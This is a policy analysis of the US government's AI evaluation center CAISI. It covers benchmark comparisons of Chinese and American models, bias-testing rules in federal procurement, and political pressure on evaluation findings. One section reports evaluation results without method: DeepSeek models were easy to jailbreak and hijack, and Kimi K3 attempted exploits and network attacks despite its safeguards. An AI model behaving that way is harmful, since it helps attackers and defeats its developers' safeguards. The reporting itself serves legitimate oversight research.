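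The definition of a lag can matter as much as the choice of models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three ways to calculate one. An analyst can compare the lagging model with the leading model that scored just above it, or with the one that scored just below it, or can compare smooth trend lines. Epoch's scores show how much the results can differ for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026 that scored 151.6. The nearest leading American model below it was GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was then eight months old. The nearest above it was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was five months old. The same scores therefore put Kimi K2.6 either five or eight months behind. The 95% interval for its score runs from 148.4, below GPT-5's score, to 159.3, above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6.

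CAISI drew trend lines, which scaling01 prefers, but it also announced that V4 performed like GPT-5 and said how old GPT-5 was. Naming a newer American model that performed slightly better than V4 could have made the gap sound smaller.

The disagreement about the trend is harder to explain. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder put CAISI's chart, which shows the American lead growing, beside one from Artificial Analysis, which shows it staying roughly constant. The Decoder suspected that CAISI had a political agenda. Epoch AI's figures are closer to those of Artificial Analysis. It put the gap between the best open-weight models and the best models overall at about 7 points in October 2025 and about 8 by May 2026.

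A lead can grow in points while staying the same in months if American progress speeds up. CAISI's private benchmarks, on which V4 did especially badly, may also have contributed. They may reveal a real weakness that other rankings miss, or happen to cover skills that Chinese companies care less about. Independent researchers would need their own private tests to find out which.

Outside scores support the progress that CAISI saw later in 2026, even though CAISI had changed its benchmarks. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, Artificial Analysis rated V4 Pro at 44, GLM-5.2 at 51 and Kimi K3 at 57 on the same scale. CAISI also ranked GLM-5.2 above V4. It tested Kimi K3 only on hacking and found it better at that than GLM-5.2.

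### Cost

There is little outside evidence on V3.1's cost. The page *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)* on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that the model solved 20% of the tasks on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark for $12.55. That put it on the "Pareto frontier", meaning no other model in the ranking was both cheaper and more accurate. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that GPT-5-mini cost less on average across many benchmarks, but it shows that V3.1 was a sensible purchase for at least one kind of work.

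Later figures show that DeepSeek's cost advantage depends on which American model it is compared with. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated the cost of running its full set of tests on different models. Kimi K2.5 cost $371, more than five times as much as DeepSeek V3.2 or gpt-oss but less than a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5. DeepSeek and gpt-oss, an American model, therefore each cost less than $75, which is less than a twentieth of the cost of GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5, both also American. V3.2 was newer and had lower prices than the DeepSeek models in CAISI's first report, so we can't tell from these figures whether that report was right. They do suggest that by January it was defensible to say both that DeepSeek was cheap and that an American model was just as cheap.

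In July, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Like CAISI, it found V4 inexpensive, but the gap was much larger because CAISI had compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model of similar ability. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI published no cost comparison for it, though one could have helped an official who wanted to discourage companies from buying Chinese models.

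### Jailbreaks and agent hijacking

None of the academic studies above repeated CAISI's jailbreaking or hijacking tests on DeepSeek's models, so CAISI's work is the only evidence that the models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. Other researchers could check this figure, but they would have to run the weights themselves. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that tests of the developers' hosted services might give different results, especially on security.

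Indirect evidence makes it plausible that DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that the models with the strictest political limits were not the hardest to get around. A model can therefore refuse many questions about Tiananmen and still be easy to jailbreak, the combination CAISI reported for DeepSeek. But political requests differ from requests for malware, and the study does not support any particular number.

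CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated network. They ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, so this result does not show that American models are safer. The result also came ten months after the DeepSeek report and concerns a different company's model.

### The findings side by side

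| CAISI's finding | Outside measurement | Same version? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek repeats four times as many false narratives as US models | Pan and Xu: completely inaccurate two to four times as often | Unclear | Direction and rough size, on a different measure |
| R1-0528 is heavily censored, mainly in Chinese | China Media Project: 2% complete answers in Chinese, English fairly open | Yes | Direction; the scales differ |
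| V3.1 trails the best US model | Epoch AI: 138.5 against 150.0 | Yes | Direction |
| V3.1 costs more than GPT-5-mini | Princeton: good value on one benchmark | Yes | Not a direct test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking is a modest improvement on V3.1 | Epoch AI: more than half the distance to GPT-5 | Yes | Direction, but a larger improvement |
| V4 is eight months behind | Epoch AI: four months for the best open models; seven in its earlier US–China comparison | No, averages | Direction; the size depends on the definition |
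| V4 is cheap for its ability | Artificial Analysis: $0.04 per task | Yes | Direction; larger gap with larger US models |
| R1-0528 is easy to hijack and jailbreak | No repeat in these studies | — | Unchecked |

Every outside measurement in the table that directly tests one of CAISI's claims agrees with CAISI's own in direction. Some results outside the table differ. The chart that The Decoder took from Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap where CAISI shows a growing one, and Epoch AI ranks R1-0528 above V3.1, though their intervals overlap. The broad agreement is still good evidence that CAISI did not invent its results, but the sources are not fully independent. Epoch's index draws on many benchmarks, and if these include public tests that CAISI also used, any flaws in those tests would affect both sets of results.

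### Choosing the model, the question and the date

Outside results that match CAISI's cannot show that it chose its subjects neutrally. In July 2025, two months before the first report, Alibaba released an open-weight version of Qwen3 that Epoch scored at 145.3, slightly above GPT-5-mini and almost 7 points above DeepSeek V3.1. If CAISI had used Qwen3 to represent China, the gap to GPT-5 would have been less than 5 points instead of more than 11, and Lutnick would have had trouble describing China as "trailing far behind". CAISI had a respectable reason to start with DeepSeek, which was much more famous and whose downloads were growing quickly. But replicating the DeepSeek tests would not reveal whether anyone had considered Qwen3 and rejected it because it was too good.

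The choice of question can favor one country in the same way. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily models help with information operations, such as spreading false political claims. Most Western models complied more often than the Chinese ones. The researchers then tried 50 factual claims critical of Beijing and concluded that censorship explained part of the low compliance of two Chinese companies' models. A government that wanted to praise Chinese AI could still publish the raw compliance rates and call the models safer. CAISI asked how often models repeat Beijing's narratives, which is a fair question but was always likely to make Chinese models look worse.

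*R1dacted* appeared in May 2025 and the China Media Project's analysis in June, before the White House ordered CAISI to study party talking points in July. Both are better checks on CAISI because they came first, so the researchers could not have been copying its approach. They also add to the evidence that officials knew roughly what result to expect, so the White House could ask for an embarrassing one without interfering in the test.

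Outside scores can't explain why a report came out on a particular day either. CAISI published its first evaluation in the same week that DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with lower prices. The scores for V3.1 would have been the same whether the timing was a coincidence or CAISI deliberately rushed the report. Finding out which it was would take internal emails, drafts or testimony from the people who set the date.

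## Testing models for ideological bias

The Trump administration also made rules about political slant in American models, but it left enforcement to the agencies that buy AI and gave CAISI no role. CAISI's own political assignment, the Action Plan's clause on Communist Party talking points, covers only Chinese models. CAISI therefore didn't have to measure slant in American models, which is very hard because researchers disagree about how a neutral model would behave. The same answers can look fair or biased depending on the scoring rule chosen.

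### The order and the budget office's memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025, the day the White House released the Action Plan. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agency heads to buy only language models that developers built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
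- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in the answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Because that sentence includes the word "intentionally", no benchmark score could prove a violation on its own. A test can detect that a model leans left, but it can't show whether anyone at the company wanted it to, since the lean may come from the text the model learned from.

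The order gives three examples of the behavior it is meant to prevent. One unnamed model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve image generation, although the order's requirements cover only models that produce text.

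The order gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance. OMB had to consult the government's procurement chiefs and the President's science adviser, but the order doesn't mention NIST or CAISI. OMB published the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), as memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, three weeks late. It gives CAISI no role either. Like any other office, CAISI has to follow the memorandum when it buys a language model, but the memorandum exempts agencies' work on test methods and standards for general use, which covers much of what NIST does on AI.

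Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this. Agencies can also ask about content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. They can also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics.

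The memorandum requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts and, where feasible, into existing ones. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, and the order makes it pay for removing the model. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, and they expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

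None of this obliges the government to test a model. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that runs several bias tests can report only the most flattering result. But to run its own tests, the government would need a definition of neutrality precise enough to score models against, and OMB did not supply one.

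### How the rules changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Each version required less neutrality than the one before or gave vendors more protection, with a few exceptions.

| Document | Neutrality requirement | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favor of dogmas "such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgments | Left to agencies |
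| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Vendors report their own tests if an agency asks |
| GSA's draft, March 2026 | Names DEI again | Government may use its own secret benchmarks |
| GSA's draft, June 2026 | Omits DEI; covers training data and system prompts | Secret benchmarks, but written notice before termination |
| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity | Government may still assess "unsolicited ideological content" |

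The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have allowed the government to test a contractor's model at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". GSA would not have had to disclose the tests or its methods. The draft also gave contractors no time to fix a problem and no right to an explanation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), so a company could have lost a contract because of a test it had never seen.

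In June GSA added both protections, but it also specified that contractors must not introduce partisan judgments through the selection of training data, fine-tuning or system prompts (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The benchmarks would still have been secret.

GSA received more than 75 comments. Many contractors sell access to other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, said these contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

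The final clause took effect on October 19, and GSA had planned to add it to its main catalog of contracts in November, as the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors no longer explicitly promise neutrality, because the final clause drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most of the language about unbiased principles. The government can still test models for neutrality, and it may now suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

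CAISI could enter this process through its March 2026 agreement to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, a platform that gives federal employees access to AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists performance, security and functionality as the areas to evaluate. GSA added that CAISI would help it "select and interpret benchmarks". Neither announcement mentions bias. But GSA released its draft clause on ideological testing the same month, so it could easily ask CAISI for help with benchmarks for that testing too, though there is no public evidence that it has.

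As of late 2026, CAISI does not appear to have published a test of an American model for ideological bias. The closest it came was asking American models its questions about Chinese Communist Party narratives, which do not cover American party politics.

### How researchers measure slant

The simplest method is a questionnaire. Testers ask a model whether it agrees with statements on topics such as taxes or immigration, then use its replies to place it on a left-right scale. The test costs little and is easy to repeat, but few people use a chatbot to fill in political questionnaires, and the replies may not predict how the model will summarize a news story.

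*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire results with behavior and concluded that a single left–right scale is not enough to describe a model's politics. Closed models scored markedly more progressive on cultural issues than open-weight ones. When classifying news articles, the models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

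This is a serious problem for automated tests of bias, which often use another AI model to score answers. A grader with these tendencies would find left-wing slant in neutral answers and miss slant on the far right. Its results would tend to confirm the administration's suspicions about American models, even if every official involved acted honestly.

*IssueBench* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. It combines 212 political issues, each phrased in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing tasks, which gives 2,490,576 prompts. Both the issues and the templates come from real conversations between people and chatbots. The paper uses these prompts to test eight models. A model has an "issue bias" if it consistently takes the same position on an issue across many requests. Using many templates helps separate a real tendency from the effect of one odd phrasing.

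The researchers say that not all issue bias is undesirable and that on some issues they would want a model to take a consistent stance. Their method can measure how consistent a model's stance is, but someone else has to decide which issues call for consistency.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to judge the anonymized answers, shown in pairs. The respondents made 180,126 assessments. They saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning, and one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, reports that respondents perceived a left-wing slant in nearly every model on 18 of the questions.

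Democrats also perceived the slant, so the finding is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that respondents rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Briefly instructing the models to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

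But user ratings measure perceived slant, and people can see an accurate answer as slanted if they dislike the facts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their result, since most of their topics involve conflicts between values. They caution, though, that perceived slant is only one of several criteria a policymaker might use. The ratings also depend on who gives them, and a sample of Swedes or Texans would probably put the political center somewhere else.

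AI companies also have their own tests. In October 2025 OpenAI published a definition of political bias and a method for measuring it in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The company wrote a reference answer for each prompt, based on its own rules for how its models should behave, and graded responses on five kinds of bias, including belittling the user's view and amplifying it. It found its models "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, according to the summary reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide. The bias was usually a personal opinion, lopsided coverage or charged language. GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models.

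A 30% reduction means little without the starting level. OpenAI also wrote the definition of neutrality and the reference answers itself. Its result does not necessarily contradict the survey, which came out in May 2025, before GPT-5. The two methods could disagree even on the same models, because survey respondents judge answers by their own ideas of neutrality rather than OpenAI's definition.

Anthropic has reported political-bias results for each of its models since February 2025. Testers give a model paired prompts on the same topic from opposite political sides and check whether it treats them alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the responses of Claude and its competitors. To check this grader, the company had OpenAI's GPT-5 score a sample of 250 prompts.

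The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them was neutral and seemed helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

### One pair of prompts, two verdicts

Much can depend on such a disagreement. Suppose one user asks a model for a persuasive essay arguing that Congress should raise the minimum wage, and another asks for one arguing that it should not. The model writes a strong essay for the first user but gives the second a polite and accurate overview of both sides.

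Under an "equal help" rule, the grader scores each response from 0 to 5 on how well it does the task, and calls the pair biased if the scores differ by more than one point. The essay gets 5 and the overview gets 1, so the model counts as biased to the left.

Under a "no unrequested opinions" rule, the grader counts partisan judgments that the user did not ask for. The first essay is one-sided, but the user asked for that, so the count is zero. The overview contains no partisan judgments, so the model passes.

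Both rules are reasonable. The first suits an employee who needs the essay. The second is closer to the part of the executive order that allows partisan judgments when a user prompts them. But the order also forbids manipulating responses in favor of a dogma, and helping only one side could count as manipulation. An official would have to decide which reading of the order to score models against.

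Over a whole test, the choice can change the headline. Suppose the model gets 100 such pairs and behaves as follows:

| Number of pairs | What the model does | Equal help | No unrequested opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Writes both essays equally well | Pass | Pass |
| 15 | Writes one essay and offers a neutral overview instead of the other | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | Writes one essay and lectures the other user about politics | Fail | Fail |
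| Total passed | | 80% | 95% |

A government could truthfully report that the model is biased one time in five or one time in twenty, depending on which rule it uses. If officials commit to a rule in advance, as CAISI says it did with its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4, they can't choose one after seeing both numbers, but they could still guess which rule would give the result they want.

The choice of pairs is just as political. Suppose the testers add ten pairs in which one user asks the model to explain why human activity is the main cause of recent global warming and the other asks it to explain why it isn't. A truthful model answers the first question and corrects the premise of the second, so it fails all ten pairs under the equal-help rule. The same model's score drops from 80% (80 out of 100) to 73% (80 out of 110). A strict version of the paired-prompt test therefore penalizes behavior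 that the order's truth-seeking principle requires. The testers can avoid this conflict by leaving the pairs out, but to do so they have to decide that the question has a settled answer.

### Arguments about the policy

The best evidence for the policy is the user survey. If Democrats and Republicans both find that models lean left, a government that serves both has reason to care whether the models it gives its employees are slanted. A slanted model could affect how an agency summarizes public comments or answers letters from citizens. The government is also a customer, and no company has a right to a federal contract. The order says that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace.

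Leaving the matter to companies is not neutral either. Hall argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that, without better tools, technology executives will decide the ideological direction of models on their own. He thinks this could lead to healthy competition between models with different views, or to an information system controlled by billionaires.

Critics object more to the vagueness of the terms than to the aim. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that she wants evaluations for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worried that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with a company because of it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed GSA's retreat in the final clause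 with a "hallelujah". She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

The order's defenders could reply that it deliberately avoids detail. It directs OMB to account for technical limits and "avoid over-prescription", and it lets vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as system prompts. This flexibility protects companies from rigid rules but gives more discretion to the officials who judge compliance.

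The order's treatment of DEI, the only ideology it names, is also a problem for its claim to neutrality. It counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, but researchers study both, and an employee who asks for the evidence on hiring discrimination needs an answer that discusses them. The exemption for judgments that the user prompts would probably cover that request. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover an answer that mentions discrimination as one possible cause when someone asks why two neighborhoods have different average incomes. Leaving it out to be safe might make the answer less truthful, and the order gives no rule for choosing between its two principles.

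Another objection is that purchasing rules can influence what everyone else reads, because developers usually sell versions of the same model to the government and the public, and changing the training for one customer is expensive. Trump expressed this wider aim at the signing, when he encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025)).

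This objection has a good answer, at least in principle. A short neutrality instruction reduced the slant that users perceived, so an agency could add one to its own version of a model and leave the public's version unchanged. OMB's memorandum already lets agencies ask about customizable instructions of this kind. The instruction also makes models more ambivalent, so someone who needs a persuasive essay may get an overview instead, but the agency could change the instruction for that task.

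GSA's final clause reduces the pressure on companies without removing it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Will that an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor", though the shorter text leaves less opportunity for political misuse. How much less will depend on the tests the government runs. Secret questions would have the same drawback as CAISI's private test of party narratives. GSA could reduce that drawback by publishing the scoring rule and a sample of graded answers.

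CAISI would be an obvious choice to design such a test, since it has more experience with evaluations than most purchasing offices. But it would then have to judge the politics of companies whose voluntary cooperation it needs for its security work. It would also be working under an order that already specifies which bias to look for.

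## Pressure on findings at CAISI and at other government bodies

There is no public evidence that an official has altered a CAISI measurement or asked the staff to alter one. But officials have removed a director after four days, deleted an announcement about testing agreements and reportedly halted the center's reports. Elsewhere in the US government, including in the Commerce Department, officials have rewritten findings they disliked, asked for softer ones or fired the person responsible for them. Those cases suggest what interference at CAISI might look like and how long it could stay hidden.

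### Directors and their departures

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office and a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal, 2025). Biden's Commerce Secretary had chosen her, so her departure was unremarkable. Reports of deep cuts at NIST and the institute followed later that month. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department responded when Fortune (2025) asked about the cuts.

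NIST itself had temporary leadership for most of the next year and a half. Craig Burkhardt returned to the agency in January 2025 as a White House appointee and also served as acting director, according to the Commerce Department's *Craig Burkhardt* page. Slides from NIST (2025) list acting heads of finance, legal affairs and standards coordination, among others. Arvind Raman, the permanent director, was not sworn in until June 30, 2026 (ANSI (2026)). Acting officials are easy to replace, which gives them less standing to refuse a request from the Secretary's office.

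The most contested change at CAISI came in April 2026, when the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, but he lasted only four days. The department said it had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Both accounts could be true, since the department may have turned to Fall because the White House objected to Burns.

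Someone who had recently worked at Anthropic would have had a real conflict of interest in judging its models, though the usual remedy is to keep them out of those tests. The administration was also in a dispute with the company. Two months earlier, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Burns had no time to publish anything, so his removal can't have been punishment for a finding. Staff may still have learned from it that ties to an American company the administration dislikes are dangerous, and that could affect how they write about Anthropic's models.

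Fall resigned in July, about six weeks after the press reported the order to stop publishing. A Commerce official said he was never meant to stay long, according to Quartz (2026), citing Axios. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. No public evidence supports that description of Fall's departure. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the Associated Press found in November that the center still had no permanent head.

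### Money

The Associated Press's figure of $10 million a year leaves out a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and puts the center's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's and Transformer puts it at almost six times, but both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

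Congress has moved toward giving the center more resources. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million, according to Transformer, but Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed before lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

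A small budget forces the center to leave most tests undone, which makes its choice of subjects matter more, though it does not bias the scores themselves. It also makes the center depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the next increase. Kratsios is one of the two White House officials whom Lutnick invited to co-manage the center. Some people quoted by ABC News welcome the closer connection because it could bring prominence and money. They may be right, but a center that gets its money through the White House will also have more to lose if its findings embarrass the White House.

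### The deleted page, the paused reports and an ignored test

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By the afternoon of May 11 the link to the department's announcement was dead, and it later redirected to the center's home page. Neither the department nor the White House gave Rozen an explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that staff at the center were told to take the page down but not why. The page contained no test results, so its removal restricted publication of an announcement rather than a finding.

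The order to pause reports followed in June. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Gizmodo, linked it to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a reasonable motive for withholding some details, but rivalry between agencies is another possible motive. The Next Web described a "knife fight" in May between the Commerce Department, national security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models, and aides who opposed regulation. The office of Sean Cairncross, who reportedly helped give the order, had proposed a large AI evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence, which would have competed with CAISI. If rivalry was the reason, officials may have paused the reports regardless of what CAISI had found.

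The complaints from Congress concern Chinese models more than American ones. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd praised the center for exposing DeepSeek's weaknesses. Khanna, in his, objected that it had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. He asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for either, and why officials had blocked its reports. Neither man asked for a particular result, but the letters show that members of both parties want findings on Chinese models' flaws, and the center's staff can recognize that preference as clearly as an order from the Secretary.

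Officials can also disregard a finding. If it is unpublished, they can ignore it and have little reason to risk changing it. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's restricted models only days before the export controls of June 12 took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The department had results from its own testing center but apparently gave them little weight.

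### Who can change a report before release

CAISI does not appear to have published a list of the people who must approve its evaluations, but the general rules of NIST and the Commerce Department partly show who they are.

Expert readers, managers and an editorial review board normally check the methods in NIST's technical publications and whether the conclusions follow from the data. This review catches mistakes and makes a crude alteration harder to hide, because several people have seen the draft. It is less clear whether every CAISI evaluation goes through the full process. Some have been long technical reports, but the one on Kimi K2 Thinking was a short web page.

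A 2008 Commerce Department order on public communications provides the most concrete protection against pressure from superiors. It creates a category called "fundamental research communications", which covers research results of the kind scientists ordinarily publish. The head of the agency or a delegate must approve such a document before release, but may not base the decision on what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. The category excludes classified and proprietary information, as well as documents that themselves discuss policy, budgets or management. Press releases go through public-affairs offices instead.

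This rule would probably have protected the benchmark tables in the DeepSeek evaluation's technical report. It would have done little to protect the press release, with its national security warnings and statement from Lutnick, which is the text most people read. The rule also excludes proprietary information, so it does not protect tests of unreleased American models, which companies share in confidence.

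NIST also has a scientific-integrity policy, as other research agencies do. Such policies forbid officials to suppress or distort findings for political reasons and give employees somewhere to complain, but they are effective only as far as someone enforces them. Since July 2026 the director of NIST, who approves research communications or names the person who does, has also been acting head of CAISI. While one person holds both posts, disagreement between the heads of NIST and CAISI can no longer alert others to a problem.

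In October, Reuters relayed news of a planned move of three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The move would complicate this further, because the department wrote its order for people who report to the head of a Commerce agency.

### The order on "Gold Standard Science"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303 on May 23, 2025, eleven days before Lutnick announced CAISI. The order requires federal science to meet nine standards, including that it be reproducible and transparent, communicate error and uncertainty, undergo unbiased peer review and accept negative results. Few scientists would object to these standards, and the order points to real problems, such as published studies that others cannot repeat.

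The dispute over the order is about who enforces it. The order returned agencies' scientific-integrity policies to the versions in force on January 19, 2021, undoing changes made under Biden. It also required each agency to set up a process for handling alleged violations, overseen by a "senior appointee" whom the agency's head chooses. That appointee will usually be a political one. The process can lead to discipline and to corrections of scientific information. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that appointees could use it to discredit research they disliked.

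CAISI's work would be vulnerable to such a charge because outsiders cannot reproduce its private benchmarks. An appointee who disliked a result could call it a violation and demand a correction, and the complaint would be partly true. The order could also be used to demand more disclosure from CAISI. It tells agencies to release, with some exceptions, the data and models behind scientific information likely to affect important policies or private decisions. A report that tells American companies which AI model to avoid seems to fit that description. Under a strict reading, CAISI should have published at least some of its questions about Communist Party narratives, along with the graded answers. No one appears to have used the order against a CAISI evaluation in either way.

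### How visible would an altered result be?

Information leaks from the center. Reuters noticed the deleted page within a week, and the Journal reported the pause a week after the order that led to it. But fear of reprisals evidently keeps some information from getting out. The two former officials who described the new reporting lines to the Associated Press insisted on anonymity to protect people still working there.

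An order to change a score would shock the staff more than a deleted web page, but fewer people might know of it. Suppose someone starts with a 10% suspicion that an official altered a published score on a Chinese model, and thinks there is an even chance that such an alteration would have come out by now. If nothing has come out, the suspicion should fall to about 5%. If the score concerned an unreleased American model and CAISI never published it, the chance of discovery might be only one in twenty, and the suspicion would fall only to about 9.5%. The lack of evidence is therefore mildly reassuring about the published reports, but provides almost no reassurance about unpublished evaluations.

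The history of other agencies helps to judge how such things come out. The table gives four American cases and one British one.

| Case | Kind of control | What happened to the finding | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | Publication | Forecast unchanged; the agency disowned a correct statement about it | Open dispute, then two investigations |
| US jobs figures, 2025 | Pressure on results | Unchanged | The President announced it |
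| Venezuela and Tren de Aragua, 2025 | Attempted control of results | Main conclusion survived | Records request and leaked emails |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | Method | NIST recommended a suspect algorithm for years | Outside cryptographers, then leaked documents |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Agenda | No finding involved | Ministers announced it |

### Hurricane Dorian

On September 1, 2019, Trump wrote on Twitter that Hurricane Dorian would likely hit Alabama, among other states, harder than expected. About 20 minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham told the public that Alabama would see no impacts. Earlier forecasts had given a small part of the state a low chance of tropical-storm winds, but by the time Trump posted, forecasters expected the storm to turn away. The Weather Service belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which,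 like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department.

Trump defended his claim for days and displayed a forecast map that someone had extended into Alabama with a marker. On September 6, NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticizing the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms". Three days later, the New York Times reported that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had threatened to fire senior NOAA officials over the contradiction. The department denied this.

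NOAA's acting chief scientist asked for an investigation. A panel of the National Academy of Public Administration concluded in 2020 that the agency's acting administrator, Neil Jacobs, and its former communications director had violated NOAA's scientific-integrity policy by helping issue the statement without consulting the forecasters it criticized. The department's inspector general traced the statement to a request from the White House and found that the Secretary's staff had run the process.

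Officials left the forecast models and storm track unchanged but altered what NOAA told the public about them. Of these cases, this one is the most comparable to CAISI's because it involved the same department, and the pressure ran from the White House through the Secretary's office to an agency head. It also suggests looking for political influence in the press release for the DeepSeek evaluation, which resembles the NOAA statement and went further than the technical report, although no one has shown that officials outside NIST wrote the release's stronger passages.

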